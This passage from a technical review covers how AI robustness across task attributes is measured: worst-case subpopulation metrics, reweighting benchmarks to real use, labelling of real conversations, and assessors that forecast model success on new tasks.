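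Those items also have to be different enough from one another. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) uses a hierarchical model that clusters prompts by meaning and gives each cluster a single success rate. On four sets of attacks against two small language models, the number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of independent ones. At the upper end, 100 prompts are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. Pooling similar prompts reduced the error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%.

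How evaluators choose the additional items matters as much as how many they add. Kawano and colleagues sampled from conversations in which users had rated every response, making rejected responses about twice as likely to appear. A company gets a similar skew when it mainly reviews conversations that users complain about. In the study, the estimated satisfaction was wrong by about the same amount however many ratings were drawn, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

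## How is robustness across attributes put into a number?

People choosing between two systems, or deciding whether one is good enough to deploy, usually want a single number rather than a set of success curves. Several measures are in use, and they can rank the same systems in opposite orders. The table shows three invented systems on a test with four demand levels and the same number of items at each level. The last column assumes that levels 1 to 4 make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of real use.

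| System | Error at levels 1 to 4 | Average | Gap | Slope per level | Worst group | Reweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% | 20% | 40 points | 13 points | 45% | 26.5% |
| D | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| E | 44%, 45%, 46%, 47% | 45.5% | 3 points | 1 point | 47% | 46% |

### Four simple measures

The gap is the highest error rate minus the lowest. E has a far smaller gap than C, although C makes fewer errors at every level. A developer could shrink C's gap by making C worse on easy items. The gap also tends to grow when an evaluator divides the items more finely, because the highest and lowest of many noisy rates lie further apart. If a system's true error rate were 20% in each of 20 groups of 50 items, the observed gap would typically be about 21 points.

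The slope is the average rise in error per level, and it also fails to reveal a system that is bad everywhere. It depends on the shape the analyst assumes. C's error rises by 5, then 10, then 25 points, so a straight line predicts 39.5% at level 4, where the actual error is 45%. A logistic curve fits better because the odds of an error grow by more similar factors of 2.1, 2.3 and 3.3. A slope also requires an attribute whose values have an order, so it can't be used for topics, for example.

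Many machine-learning researchers report the worst group's score instead. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Change is Hard* that this is the same as the score under the least favourable mix of the groups, because no mix can have a higher error rate than its worst group. C's error can't exceed 45% under any mix of levels, as long as the error at each level stays the same. The measure doesn't reflect how common the worst group is or how the system does on the other groups.

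Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found that raising the worst group's accuracy can lower other measures, such as precision, the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One classifier finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 18 healthy patients. Another finds 85 and wrongly flags 135. If the groups are the ill and the healthy, the second classifier has higher worst-group accuracy than the first (85% against 60%) but lower precision (39% against 77%).

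The reweighted average multiplies each group's error rate by its share of a stated mix of tasks and adds up the results. It depends heavily on the mix. If level 1 made up 40% of real use and level 4 only 10%, C's error would be 13.5%, and C would be a better choice than D. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives weights of 40% and 30% to two sets of mathematics problems, 20% to science questions and 10% to questions about common misconceptions. It then sensibly repeats the calculation with other weights, because a lead that disappears under a slightly different mix is weak evidence that one model is better.

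### Worst-case subpopulation performance

The worst group's score depends on where the evaluator draws the boundaries between groups. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, fix the size of the group instead. Their measure is the highest average error over all subpopulations that make up at least a share s of the data:

W(s) = the maximum, over all permitted Q, of the average of error(z) in Q

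Q is permitted if P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ s

P is the full mix of items, Q is a subpopulation, and Q′ is the rest. An item's labels are z, and error(z) is the expected error rate on items with those labels. To calculate W(s), an analyst sorts the items from highest expected error to lowest and averages the expected error over the first share s. Financial analysts call this tail average conditional value at risk and use it to measure the risk of a portfolio.

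For system C, the results are:

- All the data: 20%
- Worst three quarters: (45 + 20 + 10)/3 = 25%
- Worst half: (45 + 20)/2 = 32.5%
- Worst quarter: 45%

If 25% error is acceptable, every subpopulation containing at least three quarters of the data passes. Li and colleagues use the term "certificate of robustness" for the smallest share that passes, and a smaller share is better. D passes for subpopulations of any size, while E fails even on the full data. Unlike the gap, the certificate reflects both the spread of a system's errors and their overall level.

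The evaluator doesn't have to decide beforehand which groups matter, but the choice of labels has a large effect on the result. For fractions below a quarter of the data, C's worst-case error stays at 45%, because all level 4 items have the same labels. A further label might show that C fails 70% of the level 4 items on unfamiliar topics and 20% of the rest. If half of the level 4 items were on unfamiliar topics, the worst eighth of the data would have an error rate of 70%.

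If the labels identified every item, the worst fifth of the data would consist entirely of C's failures, with an error rate of 100%. The same would be true of any system with 20% errors, so labels that fine can't distinguish C from D. The attributes should be ones whose mix could plausibly change when people use the system.

*SHARP* (2026) uses the tail average to measure social harm in language models' answers. Its harm score for the worst 5% of prompts is 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.99 for Mistral-Large. A model can get a low score by refusing to answer, so this comparison doesn't measure usefulness.

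### Estimating the worst case from a sample

An evaluator can see whether a system passed each item, but not the expected error rate for its combination of labels. Sorting the items by their actual results would simply put all the failures first. Li and colleagues therefore estimate W(s) in steps:

1. Divide the items into several parts.
2. Set one part aside and train a model on the others to predict errors from the labels.
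3. In the part set aside, select the share s with the highest predicted errors and average the predictions.
4. Add a correction, the average difference between the actual and predicted errors on the selected items.
5. Repeat this with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

A program finds the certificate by searching for the smallest share whose estimated worst-case error is within the limit. Li and colleagues use the estimate from step 3 for this search, without the correction.

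Steps 3 and 4 give roughly the actual error rate on the items predicted to be worst. If the predictor swaps levels 2 and 3, it will select levels 4 and 2 as C's worst half, and the estimate will be 27.5% instead of 32.5%. On average, such mistakes can only lower the estimate, so a poor predictor makes a system look more robust than it is.

The certificate is an estimate from a sample, so its name overstates how certain it is. An evaluator who needs a guarantee should at least require the upper end of the confidence interval to be within the limit. The margin of error grows quickly as the subpopulation's share of the data gets smaller. The certificate also covers only subpopulations of the tested data, so it doesn't apply to kinds of task that the test lacks.

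Li and colleagues applied the measure to models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. In the worst 5% of patients, the error was up to six times the average. They also compared four classifiers that identify land use in satellite images. On images from 2002 to 2013, all four were right about 60% of the time. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss (an error measure that also penalises misplaced confidence), but a classifier based on CLIP had the lowest loss in the worst subpopulations.

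The CLIP classifier then did best on images from 2016 to 2018, with 56% accuracy, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On images from Africa, its accuracy was 38%, compared with 31% to 33% for the others. Someone choosing by average loss would have picked DenseNet IRM, which had the lowest accuracy on the later images. The demonstration is good, but it involves only four models, and Li and colleagues had included the CLIP classifier because earlier work had found such models to be robust.

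### Shifting one attribute while holding others fixed

Suppose C's four error rates belong to combinations of two attributes, with a quarter of the items in each cell:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar | 20% | 45% |

The worst half of the data consists of all the unfamiliar items, so it is irrelevant to an office that expects its tasks to get longer but no less familiar. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) lets an evaluator choose which attributes may shift and which keep their original mix.

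To hold familiarity fixed, the analyst takes the worst half of each row. These are the long items, with error rates of 10% and 45%, so the worst case is their average, 27.5%. To hold length fixed, the analyst takes the worst half of each column, which gives a worst case of 32.5%. A shift of this size in length can therefore add at most 7.5 percentage points to C's average error, and a shift in familiarity can add at most 12.5 points.

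Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. Doctors ordered a lab test for 11% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data and 23% at another hospital in the same network. The researchers held demographics and disease fixed and let test orders shift. In the worst 39% of the first hospital's data, the ordering rate was also 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on that subsample was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

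The result is encouraging but comes from a single hospital. Accuracy is also a crude measure here, because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be about 98% accurate. Li and colleagues dispute the mathematical proof behind the method, so its confidence intervals may be unreliable.

### Limiting shifts to a stated family

Even with some attributes fixed, the worst case can be unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. In the worst fifth of the data, with the rate of disease held fixed, every healthy patient gets the test and no sick patient does.

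Thams and colleagues therefore limit the shifts to a stated family. For example, the log-odds of ordering a test might rise or fall by at most 1 for everyone. A rise of 1 would take the testing rate from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. For small shifts, they approximate the new error with a quadratic formula:

error(δ) ≈ error(0) + gδ + ½hδ²

Here δ is the size of the shift, and the analyst estimates the slope g and the curvature h from the original data. The formula extends to shifts in several attributes at once.

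They applied it to a classifier that labels faces as male or female, allowing limited shifts in attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The faces came from an image generator, so they could generate new ones with shifted attributes and check the predictions. Under the worst shifts they found, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% on average; the formula had predicted a fall to 86.3%. One of these shifts raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9%.

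When they searched by reweighting the original images instead, they found milder shifts and greatly overestimated the damage, predicting 82.1% accuracy when the true figure was 88.9%. The formula is less prone to this error, but its result still depends on how large a shift is permitted. With a limit four times as large, accuracy fell by 23 points. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the limit is justified by knowledge of how the system will be used.

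### Reweighting to real use

An evaluator who knows what tasks people bring to a system doesn't need a worst case, because a reweighted average estimates the error rate they will meet. The weight of each test item is:

weight = share of real tasks with these labels / share of test items with these labels

This requires applying the same labels to a sample of real traffic, preferably with the same annotator and rubric. It also assumes that test items and real tasks with the same labels are equally hard, which is doubtful when the test items are tidier than real work.

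Large weights also make the result less precise. Suppose 5% of 1,000 test items are long, but half of real tasks are. Each long item gets a weight of 10 and each short one a weight of about 0.53. The reweighted score is about as precise as an ordinary average over 190 items, because half of it depends on only 50 long items. If the test had no long items, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

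*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) describes a way to weight programming tasks without labelling them. A model learns how likely each prompt is in an existing benchmark and in the target set of prompts, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the prompt's weight. However, the weights don't show which attributes differ between the two sets.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to suspect that unweighted averages make AI systems look too reliable. Gans places tasks along a line. A system knows the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them, with larger errors in longer gaps. Gans compares this to a bridge with a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the way on the long one, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. If the known points lie at random,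 the gap around a user's task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

The argument holds only if the benchmark counts every gap equally and users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If developers train their systems mostly on popular kinds of task, users might well see fewer errors than the model implies.

Anthropic's fourth Economic Index report introduces labels for the company's own traffic, with measures for task complexity, skill level, purpose, the AI's autonomy and success. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the data were a million Claude.ai conversations and a million transcripts from the developer interface, all from November 2025. Anthropic notes that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, much as in METR's tests. Taking failures into account roughly halved the company's forecast of productivity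 gains. However, Claude supplied these labels, including those for its own success, so it may have overlooked the same mistakes when labelling a task as when doing it.

### Labelling WildChat conversations

Outside researchers can study real use with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labelled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of these failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, for instance because they had accepted a confident but false answer.

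A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss most failures and get a skewed picture of which tasks fail. Among the ten most common subject areas, software development was the most strongly associated with visible failures, probably because programmers can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

The failure labels are less reliable than the reported agreement suggests. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of conversations (kappa 0.84), but both read the same summary of warning signs that three models had found in the transcript. When the two models read the transcripts directly, kappa was only 0.62.

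To test whether the results still held for newer models, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had four models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the same messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. This surely reflects real progress, but Opus 4.6 again judged the answers, including its own.

Their other study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), looks at the attributes of tasks and users. It used about 27,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, labelled for failure, task complexity on a scale from 1 to 5, and the user's skill with AI. A failure occurred in 64% of conversations with the most skilled users, compared with 24% for the least skilled. Judged by this gap alone, AI seems to work much worse for skilled users.

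But skilled users also brought harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 compared with 1.5. In a regression that included complexity, skill and the number of turns, success was lower for more complex tasks and higher for more skilled users. The complexity result is expected, but the skill result is harder to interpret because the annotator judged skill from the same transcript and counted pushing back after a bad answer as a sign of it. A long conversation may also be the result of a failure rather than its cause.

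Potts and Sudhof also found that the mix of real tasks can change easily. About 16% of their sample came from a single prompt for the image generator Midjourney that went viral in 2023, and most of these conversations had a complexity of 3. Another 6% seem to have come from an automated chat agent in a game, nearly all with a complexity of 1. The game conversations occurred only in the last four months, and made up about 40% of the conversations sampled in that period.

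The researchers excluded both groups from their main analysis but acknowledge that a company might want to include them. An evaluator who reweighted a benchmark to WildChat would face the same decision, and the score could depend heavily on the months chosen. Someone would also first have to label the benchmark on the same complexity scale.

### Does competence bring robustness?

If robustness came with competence, evaluators might not need a separate number for it. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue something close to this in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, though for robustness to rewording and similar changes. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that differed in wording, worked examples, random sampling or stray characters. They counted a model as consistent on a question if all 24 answers were the same.

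Performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On film reviews, where every model was right 95% to 97% of the time, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. If their errors had fallen at random across the versions, they would have been consistent on only 33% to 54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that consistency depends mainly on competence at the task, not on a general trait of the model, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring consistency.

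Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. A less accurate model need not be less consistent, since it could give the same wrong answer 24 times. The datasets also vary widely in difficulty, from film reviews to graduate-level science, which can produce a strong overall correlation even if models differ a lot on any one dataset. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in performance on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%.

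The experiment is at most indirect evidence about robustness across attributes, since none of the 24 versions made a question longer or its topic less familiar in a way that should affect success. If anything, the conclusion is a reason to break results down by attribute. System B from the opening example was much better at short tasks than at long ones, so its answers should also be less consistent on long tasks. A single consistency score would hide this difference, just as the average does.

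A low average error limits how badly a system can do on any large part of the test. If the average error is e, no group of items that makes up a share s of the data can have an error rate above e/s. With an average error of 3%, the worst quarter of the data can have an error rate of at most 12%. But the system could fail every item in a group that makes up 3% of the test, and the limit doesn't apply to kinds of task that the test left out.

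### Robustness of what, and to what?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but sets no metrics or thresholds. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that this requirement is indefinite until someone specifies "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", which correspond to the stable target and the changing modifier in Freiesleben and Grote's definition. As of November 2025, the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted described it as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do.

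Tamponi and colleagues point out that the right measure of performance depends on the use. A filter that selects safe videos for children needs high precision, because leaving out some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A system that detects shoplifters might accept false alarms to catch most thieves. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms and principles, more specific standards for each field, and a repository of tests that providers can add to.

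To show compliance, System C's provider could truthfully state that the error rate stays within 25% for every subpopulation of at least three quarters of the test data, even though C fails 45% of the items in the most demanding quarter. Labelled items let regulators specify in a standard which changes count, by naming the attributes and the smallest share of the data that has to pass. How much error to tolerate depends on the harm a failure would do, so regulators have to decide that separately for each use.

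## Do the labels predict success on tasks not yet tried?

An evaluator who already has a system's results can nearly always find labels that seem to explain them. Predicting results in advance is a stricter test, because the evaluator can't adjust the forecast afterwards. Annotators may agree perfectly on a property that makes no difference to success, and a forecast based on it will fail.

An assessor is a separate model that estimates a given system's chance of success on an item before the system tries it. The test of an assessor is stricter when the tasks are less like those it was fitted to. An assessor fitted to part of a chemistry benchmark may do well on the rest just by recognising that kind of question, so researchers also hold out whole tasks or benchmarks, whose items they call out-of-distribution.

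### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen item the system solved had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen item it failed. Suppose a system solves three items with forecasts of 90%, 70% and 40%, and fails two with forecasts of 60% and 20%. Pairing each solved item with each failed item gives six pairs. The solved item has the higher forecast in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

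Calibration error measures how far forecast success rates are from actual ones. An analyst groups items with similar forecasts, finds the gap between each group's average forecast and its actual success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the items. If a system solves 48 of 60 items with a forecast of 90%, and 14 of 40 items with a forecast of 30%, the gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

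An assessor can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Halving every forecast from a well-calibrated assessor leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes the forecasts too low. If a system solves 70% of the items, forecasting 70% for each one gives a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

Language models' forecasts of their own success show a similar split between ranking and calibration. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Most ranked the tasks better than chance, but every model overestimated its success rate. A company needs good ranking to choose the riskiest tasks to send to a person, and good calibration to predict how many of next month's tasks will fail.

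### ADeLe's assessors

Zhou and colleagues trained three kinds of assessor for each of their 15 systems. The first is a random forest that uses only an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability score. A random forest builds many decision trees on random samples of the items and averages their forecasts. One tree might split the items first by whether their logical reasoning level is above 3, then by whether they are easy to guess.

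The second assessor is also a random forest, but it uses GloVe embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. The researchers averaged the lists for all the words in a question, which discards word order. The third is a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

For familiar tasks, they divided the items into ten parts and predicted success on each part from the other nine. They repeated the test holding out whole tasks, and again holding out whole benchmarks. Each table cell gives AUROC, then calibration error. The averages give more weight to systems with higher success rates.

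| Items forecast | 19 labels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.04 |
| Held-out tasks | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.79, 0.08 |
| Held-out benchmarks | 0.75, 0.04 | 0.48, 0.11 | 0.69, 0.12 |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. The *Nature* version gives AUROCs of 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the labels, which round to the same values. (Two captions in its supplement seem to have "task" and "benchmark" swapped, which makes 0.811 look like the result for new benchmarks.)

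Microsoft's article on the project, *ADeLe*, reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B were about 88% accurate on new tasks. This figure appears to be the two models' AUROCs on familiar tasks, which were 0.88 and 0.87. On held-out benchmarks, their AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.82. AUROC also differs from accuracy. Predicting that o1 would succeed on every item would give 84% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

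The labels matched the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, and their performance fell less on new ones. The embeddings fell below chance on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of about 0.4 for GPT-4o. An assessor that uses embeddings may have learned to associate some benchmarks' vocabulary with success, which can mislead it on a benchmark with different vocabulary. Pooling results across held-out benchmarks can also be enough to push AUROC below 0.5. Leaving out a hard benchmark makes the remaining items easier on average, so an assessor that has learned only the average success rate will give the hard benchmark's items higher forecasts than it gives an easy benchmark's items when that benchmark is left out.

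Training the label-based assessor took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. But the four seconds don't include the labelling, and every new item needs 18 ratings from a large language model before the assessor can make a forecast.

### How much do 19 labels add?

The supplement to the *Nature* paper repeats the test with less information about each item. For the last row of the table, GPT-4o only rated each item's difficulty from 1 to 5.

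| Information about each item | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 labels | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader labels | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most important labels | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
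| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

On new benchmarks, the single rating gives about four fifths of the improvement over chance that all 18 ratings give together. The full set is far more useful for explaining a failure, but an evaluator who only wants a rough forecast for a new benchmark could reasonably start with the single rating.

Six labels predict success almost as well as 19. Zhou and colleagues chose the six by their importance in assessors trained on familiar tasks, so the choice may already reflect the benchmarks they later held out. The most important label was the demand for calibrating knowns and unknowns, followed by unguessability. The three labels in the fifth row also predict fairly well on familiar tasks, so some of what an assessor predicts has little to do with the abilities a benchmark is supposed to test.

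The choice of annotator mattered less than the choice of test. The average AUROC on held-out benchmarks was 0.739 with labels from DeepSeek-V3 and 0.714 with labels from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers also tried a formula that needs no training beyond the system's ability profile. For each scale, it puts the system's ability and the item's demand into the Rasch formula to get a chance of success. It then uses a generalised mean to combine the 18 chances and a term for guessing. The best version had an AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106, on the same items used to estimate the abilities. The formula is easy to understand, but its prediction falls only slightly when a system lacks one essential ability. Leaving guessing aside, suppose a system has a 90% chance on 17 scales and falls two levels short on the last, where its chance is 12%. A geometric mean gives 80%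 and an ordinary mean 86%, and the best version gives a result between the two.

### Why reasoning models are harder to predict

The average for new benchmarks hides a large difference between kinds of model.

| System | Items solved | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 70% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
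| o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.14 from familiar tasks to new benchmarks for five of the six reasoning models, and by 0.08 for the smallest. It fell by 0.03 to 0.09 for the other nine systems.

Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker results on new material. First, 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks don't cover enough combinations of demands. The demands of the chemistry benchmark ChemLLMBench, for instance, hardly overlap with those of the other benchmarks, so an assessor trained without it has few similar items in its training data. Second, ADeLe has too few extremely hard items to show where strong models fail.

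Both are plausible, but neither explains why AUROC falls more for reasoning models. Llama-3.1-405B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were tested on the same items and solved nearly the same share, yet AUROC fell by 0.05 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen. Random sampling doesn't explain the difference either, because although the reasoning models answered with more randomness, this should make them harder to predict on familiar tasks too. More likely, their failures depend on something that varies between benchmarks and that the labels don't capture.

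The results for the single difficulty rating support this view. On new benchmarks, it averaged 0.69 across the six reasoning models, almost the same as the 0.70 for the full set of labels. For GPT-4o, the full set did much better, at 0.83 compared with 0.73. The advantage of using the full set was therefore smallest for the models most like today's.

### Forecasts for coding agents

All of ADeLe's items are questions with short answers. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, forecast success on programming tasks in which an agent explores files, runs commands and revises its work. An agent here is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The method is an explanatory item response model fitted in two stages:

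1. Fit the Rasch model to existing results, which gives every agent an ability and every task a difficulty.
2. Describe each task by 15 ratings from a language model, by an embedding, or by both. The ratings cover such things as how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how easily someone could verify a solution.
3. Predict difficulty as a weighted sum of these features. The researchers use ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that the formula doesn't fit noise.
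4. Put the predicted difficulty of a new task into the Rasch formula, along with the agent's ability.

To compare agents across benchmarks, they split ability into two parts:

agent's ability = model ability + scaffold ability

A model of ability 1.2 in a scaffold worth 0.3 has a 73% chance of success on a task of difficulty 0.5. If the model and the scaffold have each appeared in earlier results, the formula can forecast how they will do together, even if nobody has tried the combination.

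SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro contain problems from real software projects, and Pro is harder. In GSO, agents must speed up programs, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has command-line tasks. The table gives AUROCs. The baseline for new tasks uses each agent's average success rate as its prediction for every task, and the ceiling is a Rasch model already fitted to the results.

| Predictor | Verified, new tasks | Pro, new tasks | GSO, new tasks | Terminal-Bench, new tasks | Pro, as a new benchmark | GSO, as a new benchmark |
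|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Embeddings | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| 15 ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Both | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Ceiling | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.913 | 0.912 |

On new tasks from a familiar benchmark, the best predictor closed a third to a half of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. For entirely new benchmarks, Ge and colleagues call the predictions a coarse first estimate. Some of the improvement over the baseline there may not come from the task features, because the baseline uses each model's raw success rate while the other predictors use Rasch abilities. Rasch abilities adjust for some models having faced harder benchmarks.

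The ratings also depend on information that a user with a new problem won't have. The annotator sees the reference solution, the tests and the state of the code as well as the problem statement. With only the problem statement, the ratings' AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified, and from 0.774 to 0.710 on GSO, which is no better than the baseline. A benchmark designer already has the solution, but the method is less useful for deciding whether to give an agent a task that nobody has solved.

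Forecasts for new agents were much better, at 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench, close to the ceilings of 0.949 and 0.935. These forecasts use other agents' results on the same tasks, so they aren't evidence about the ratings. They could still save money, since running an agent on all of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. The predicted ability of a new combination was about as accurate as an estimate from ten randomly chosen tasks.

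### Difficulty without trial runs

A good AUROC can be misleading when an analyst pools several agents. Suppose agents A and B each try ten tasks, and A solves nine and B three. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tasks gives all of A's attempts a higher forecast than all of B's. The 12 successes and 8 failures make 96 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher forecast in 63 pairs, the lower forecast in 3, and the same forecast as the failure in 30. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.81.

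*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) demonstrates this on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, with results from 497 agent configurations. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average produced 0.806, though this can't distinguish tasks within a benchmark. Ge and colleagues' baseline also gives every task the same difficulty, so their results are best read as gains over it. ADeLe's assessors each cover one system, so differences between systems don't inflate their AUROC of 0.84, and it isn't directly comparable to Ge and colleagues' 0.84.

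Krsteski and Meyer instead test whether a predictor ranks the tasks within a benchmark correctly by difficulty. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. Their main signal is entropy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes out its reasoning about a task without carrying it out. A smaller model then reads this text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments. Entropy measures the uncertainty in these probabilities, and is low where one continuation is nearly certain and high where many are plausible.

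| Features | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The combined set also includes entropy from four more models, disagreements between models, and facts about the task and its benchmark. Even so, a correlation of 0.225 is weak, and results varied widely between benchmarks. In a separate comparison of statistical methods, a random forest did best on familiar benchmarks (0.475) and worst on unseen ones (0.130). Plain linear regression did best on unseen ones (0.295), where it put 60% of pairs of tasks in the right order, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

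Krsteski and Meyer estimate that the forecasts take 25 times fewer tokens than running ten attempts at each task. A designer with a large pool of candidate tasks could use the forecasts to choose which to try first, but they are not accurate enough to replace the trials.

The researchers also suggest looking for faulty tasks by comparing predicted and actual difficulty. They give two examples from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had already audited. One lacked necessary information, and agents solved it only 9% of the time. The other showed signs of having leaked into training data, and agents solved it 72% of the time. The first was harder than predicted and the second easier. But the model had predicted the same, almost exactly average, difficulty for both, so the comparison added no information beyond the success rates.

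### Readable labels or embeddings?

When an assessor has already seen results from the same benchmark, readable labels and learned features do about equally well. ADeLe's labels tied with the fine-tuned Llama. Ge and colleagues' ratings did better than embeddings on three coding benchmarks and worse on SWE-bench Pro. Combining ratings and embeddings clearly helped only on SWE-bench Pro, where it added 0.011 to the score of the better one. The gain on GSO was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

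On new benchmarks, the labels did better in both studies, and adding embeddings made the coding forecasts worse. A likely reason is that an embedding also captures topic, format and phrasing, most of which a demand level leaves out. These features identify the benchmark an item came from, which helps with forecasts on that benchmark but misleads on a new one.

The evidence that the labels predict success on untried tasks is decent but limited. On the two held-out coding benchmarks, the labels beat embeddings by only 0.02 to 0.03. ADeLe's word embeddings were a weak baseline, since averaged word vectors can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The annotators were also much more capable than the models the labels were compared with. GPT-4o reasoned about each ADeLe item before rating it, so some of the labels' advantage may come from GPT-4o's understanding of the question.

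Krsteski and Meyer's embeddings are a partial check, because they were computed from a strong model's reasoning and still failed on unseen benchmarks. A better comparison would give a modern text model GPT-4o's full reasoning about each ADeLe item and test whether its predictions were still worse than those based on the 19 numbers.

When labels and embeddings are equally accurate, labels are the better choice for most evaluators because a person can check them. If an assessor forecasts failure on a question labelled 5 for chemistry, an expert can read the question and judge whether the 5 is right, which nobody can do for the hundreds of numbers in an embedding.

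### The strongest current systems

ADeLe's published forecasts cover models only up to o1. The strongest systems of late 2026 would probably solve most items even at the top levels, which makes their remaining failures hard to predict and the forecasts hard to judge.

When a model succeeds on nearly every task, good calibration becomes too easy to achieve, because an assessor can forecast success almost every time and be almost exactly right on average. The results for o1 already show signs of this. On held-out benchmarks, calibration error was 0.015 for o1 and 0.058 for GPT-4o, but AUROC was 0.71 for o1 and 0.83 for GPT-4o.

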